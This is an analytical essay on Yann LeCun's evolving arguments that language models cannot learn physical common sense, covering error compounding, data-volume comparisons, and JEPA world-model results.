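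Whether a model needs senses to understand words is a different question from whether it can learn that an object moves with its table. Even if a model answered every question about tables correctly, LeCun's side could still argue that it doesn't know what "table" means. In his 2023 slides, *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers recounts the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument that symbols in an AI system need a connection to the senses to have meaning. Chalmers then asks whether people need the senses to think. He cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the mind that wasn't first in the senses, and Avicenna, who imagined a man who floats in empty air, feels nothing, and still knows that he exists. If such a man could think, then thought itself doesn't require senses, and LeCun's side would need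 some other reason to say that machines require them.

### Errors that add up

LeCun also brought an argument to the debate that had nothing to do with the senses. LLMs are autoregressive: they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), LeCun let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

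P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 500-token answer less than 1%. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. A year later, he wrote more bluntly in his slides for a talk at Harvard that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (LeCun, 2024).

The arithmetic is right but rests on doubtful assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists them: e is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and a model that has gone wrong never recovers. Under these assumptions, if e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. For a model to have a 50% chance of producing 100,000 tokens without an error, e would have to be about 7 in a million.

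Dropping the last assumption changes the result completely. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each token. The chance that it is on track then levels off at

r / (r + e)

instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that is 91%, however long the answer gets. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

Models do recover from errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model is more likely to reach the right final answer when it writes out its reasoning first, even though this means producing many more tokens. LeCun's own complaint that an LLM uses the same amount of computation on every token, however difficult the question, helps to explain why. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, although each token is also another chance of error.

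LeCun was more careful about the argument in 2024, when he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He doesn't use the formula in his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, but his proposal there is open to a similar objection. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) describes a planner that applies its world model "auto-regressively", so each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, and errors can build up that way too. LeCun's remedy is to make long-range predictions at a more abstract level, with fewer details to get wrong.

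None of this matters much for the table example, because a 20-token answer about a cup would still be right 82% of the time with an error rate of 1% per token.

### Fridman's argument about cups

LeCun came closest to discussing the table again in March 2024, when he returned to Fridman's show for episode 416. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman argued that language implicitly contains the physics of everyday life. If he knocked a cup over, he said, LeCun would probably make fun of him, and the joke would contain some information about falling cups. Fridman argued that you could infer from a trillion such jokes that gravity works and mugs break.

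LeCun had not addressed this step about inference in 2022, and he now rejected it. He said most of the information of this type that we pick up as babies is "just not present in text". When Fridman asked whether this was obvious, he said, "Yeah, totally," and he gave no new evidence for it.

Still, he had given some ground. In 2022 he had said that a machine trained on text was "never" going to learn about the table. Now he said "most" of the information was missing and predicting words would "most probably" not produce a world model. He also conceded that a system could probably learn from text that he can't get from New York to Paris by snapping his fingers. That is a fact about the physical world that everyone knows and hardly anyone has a reason to write down. If a model can learn that from text, it's hard to see why it could never learn that a cup moves with its table. LeCun fell back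 on the claim that there are probably more complex situations that an LLM has never encountered and couldn't judge.

In the same interview, he gave an explanation that would account for correct answers about tables. People ask similar questions, he said, so developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what users will ask, but the model produces nonsense on the long tail of unusual questions that remain. He said such a system ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially". He made the same point to James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation for the journal *Dædalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A system can seem amazingly smart, he said, and then fail on a very basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

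On LeCun's view, a chatbot gets the table question right because it has trained on something similar, and it should fail when someone changes the details. The early evidence was mixed. GPT-4 gave a sensible plan for stacking a laptop on nine eggs, which is evidence against his explanation, but it also proposed putting a full glass of water on a marshmallow, as his explanation would predict.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

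LeCun's best-known argument from the 2024 interview compares quantities of data. He put the text used to train an LLM at about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and said it would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, so the child has received

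16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

through vision alone. That is more than 50 times as much as the model.

The figure for the optic nerve was probably ten times too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checked his numbers, found an estimate of about 2 megabytes per second. LeCun himself used that rate in his April 2026 slides, where he counted 2 million nerve fibres carrying about one byte per second each. By then he also put the training text at 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes. Both changes shrank the child's lead:

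| Figures used | Text (bytes) | Child's vision (bytes) | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 interview | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 |
| March 2024 text, corrected nerve rate | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
| April 2026 slides | 9 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 |

The slide still says that a four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM", which is true by a small margin. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that three months later, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he said only that the child has seen "as much". Little remains of the original argument that text is tiny next to what a child sees. The remaining argument is that a child gets a similar amount of data in four years and learns very different things from it.

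Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count, the equivalent of more than 10,000 novels. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, and according to the post fact-checking the figures, the real information content of vision is probably orders of magnitude lower. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still learn how cups and tables behave. LeCun could answer that they have touch, which he says has a similar bandwidth. He could also say that repetition is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs recurring patterns.

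LeCun's byte count supports a claim that text has too little information for human-level intelligence, but not his claim that this particular fact is absent from text. Even if vision did carry 50 times as much useful information, text could still contain the rule that things move with whatever they rest on, because the rule is short. Since 2022, LeCun has put most of his effort into the argument about quantity.

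### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In 2022 LeCun hoped that a system could learn physical common sense by predicting video. By 2024 he was saying that the obvious method, predicting pixels, had failed because of a problem he had mentioned in 2022, that a network can't list every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had tried for ten years to learn good representations by this method, and called one large family of attempts "a complete failure".

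JEPA is his way around this. It has an encoder, E, which turns an input into a list of numbers (a representation), and a predictor, P. During training, the system sees a video with parts hidden, x, and the full video, y. It learns to make

P(E(x)) ≈ E(y)

so it predicts the representation of the full video. For a cup on a moving table, the representation could keep the position of the cup and drop the grain of the wood. The danger is that the encoder finds a trivial solution. If it gives the same output for every video, every prediction is perfect and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA goes into preventing it.

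The best evidence that this teaches a system some physics comes from a 2025 paper by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, which LeCun cites in his slides. They borrowed a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that surprise them. The researchers showed V-JEPA, a version of JEPA for video, pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. They measured surprise as the distance between the representation the model predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames. V-JEPA passed if this distance was larger for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

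V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, while models that predict pixels and multimodal LLMs such as Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much closer to chance. Training on about a week of video was enough to beat guessing. These results fit LeCun's view well, because the model learned without text or stated rules that objects don't just disappear. But it scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. The comparison with LLMs was also uneven, because the researchers measured V-JEPA's surprise from its internal predictions, while the LLMs had to judge the clips in words.

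V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, was trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot data, it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded roughly 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. This shows more than a correct answer about a table can, because the robot has to find an object and move it.

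However, IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark that Meta researchers released the same year, uses more complex and realistic scenes. People were almost always right, while most models, including those trained on video, scored around 50%. Training on video had not given these systems anything like a child's grasp of physics. The models in these comparisons are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, especially multimodal LLMs.

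More recent evidence comes largely from people close to LeCun. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from his circle in late May 2026 supported JEPA's training target and showed that current models are still brittle. A direct test of LeCun's example would be easy to build in the style of IntPhys, with one clip in which someone pushes a table and the cup on it moves too, and another in which the cup stays behind in mid-air.

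### After leaving Meta

According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He said at the RAISE Summit that Zuckerberg had backed his work on world models, but that Meta's AI organisation had turned that year to catching up on LLMs. He also said that the applications he has in mind, such as controlling power plants and factories, didn't suit a company that doesn't sell to industry. He co-founded the Paris-based AMI Labs, which Quartz reported had raised $1.03 billion to build world models. He now has a large financial interest in LLMs being a dead end, though he held that view long before he had the company.

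His language about LLMs grew stronger around this time. In December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), he called the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up LLMs, adding synthetic data and improving reinforcement learning "complete bullshit". "It's just never going to work," he said. This was a broader claim than the one he made in 2022, when he said "never" about a fact that any child knows. He also said the hardest problem in AI is to reach the intelligence of a dog. The Decoder compares his doubts about scaling to those of Gary Marcus, though Marcus would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, while LeCun wants a different kind of neural network.

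He has been more generous about what LLMs have achieved. In *Dædalus* he said he was surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text". He had expected prediction from video to be the key, but it turned out to be much harder. In 2024 he had told Fridman that LLMs "can't really reason". In his April 2026 slides, he acknowledges that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks why it still can't clear the dinner table, an example that again involves a table but now requires physical action.

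This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa. LeCun's usual evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help. He is right that this needs explaining, but self-driving systems learn from cameras and other sensors, so their failures show that learning from video is also hard, not that text is the problem.

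LeCun accepts this, which is why his objection has changed. In 2022 he objected to the models' training data. In 2024 he dismissed adding vision to LLMs as "basically hacks", partly because nobody had trained those systems on video. In his 2026 slides, he says token-based generative models "simply do not work" with complex, noisy data such as video, and advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. His objection now covers multimodal models and video generators as well as text-only models.

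LeCun's newer claim is harder to test. In *Dædalus* he described systems that use an LLM to propose many candidate answers and a second network to choose the best. He said they are "no longer pure LLMs", and that their search is a very primitive form of what he has in mind. If every successful addition turns an LLM into something else, no success can count against his claim about LLMs. It would help if he named a task that such hybrids will still fail at, as he did for LLMs with the table example.

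In *Ep 86* (2026) of the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast, dated 15 May 2026, LeCun predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027, according to the summary in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. The forecast is about what people in the industry will think, so it could come true without JEPA outperforming anything, or fail even if he is right about the technology.

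LeCun had not changed his mind by the autumn. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, and said this was because the sequences are so predictable. He also said that language had turned out to be easy for machines.
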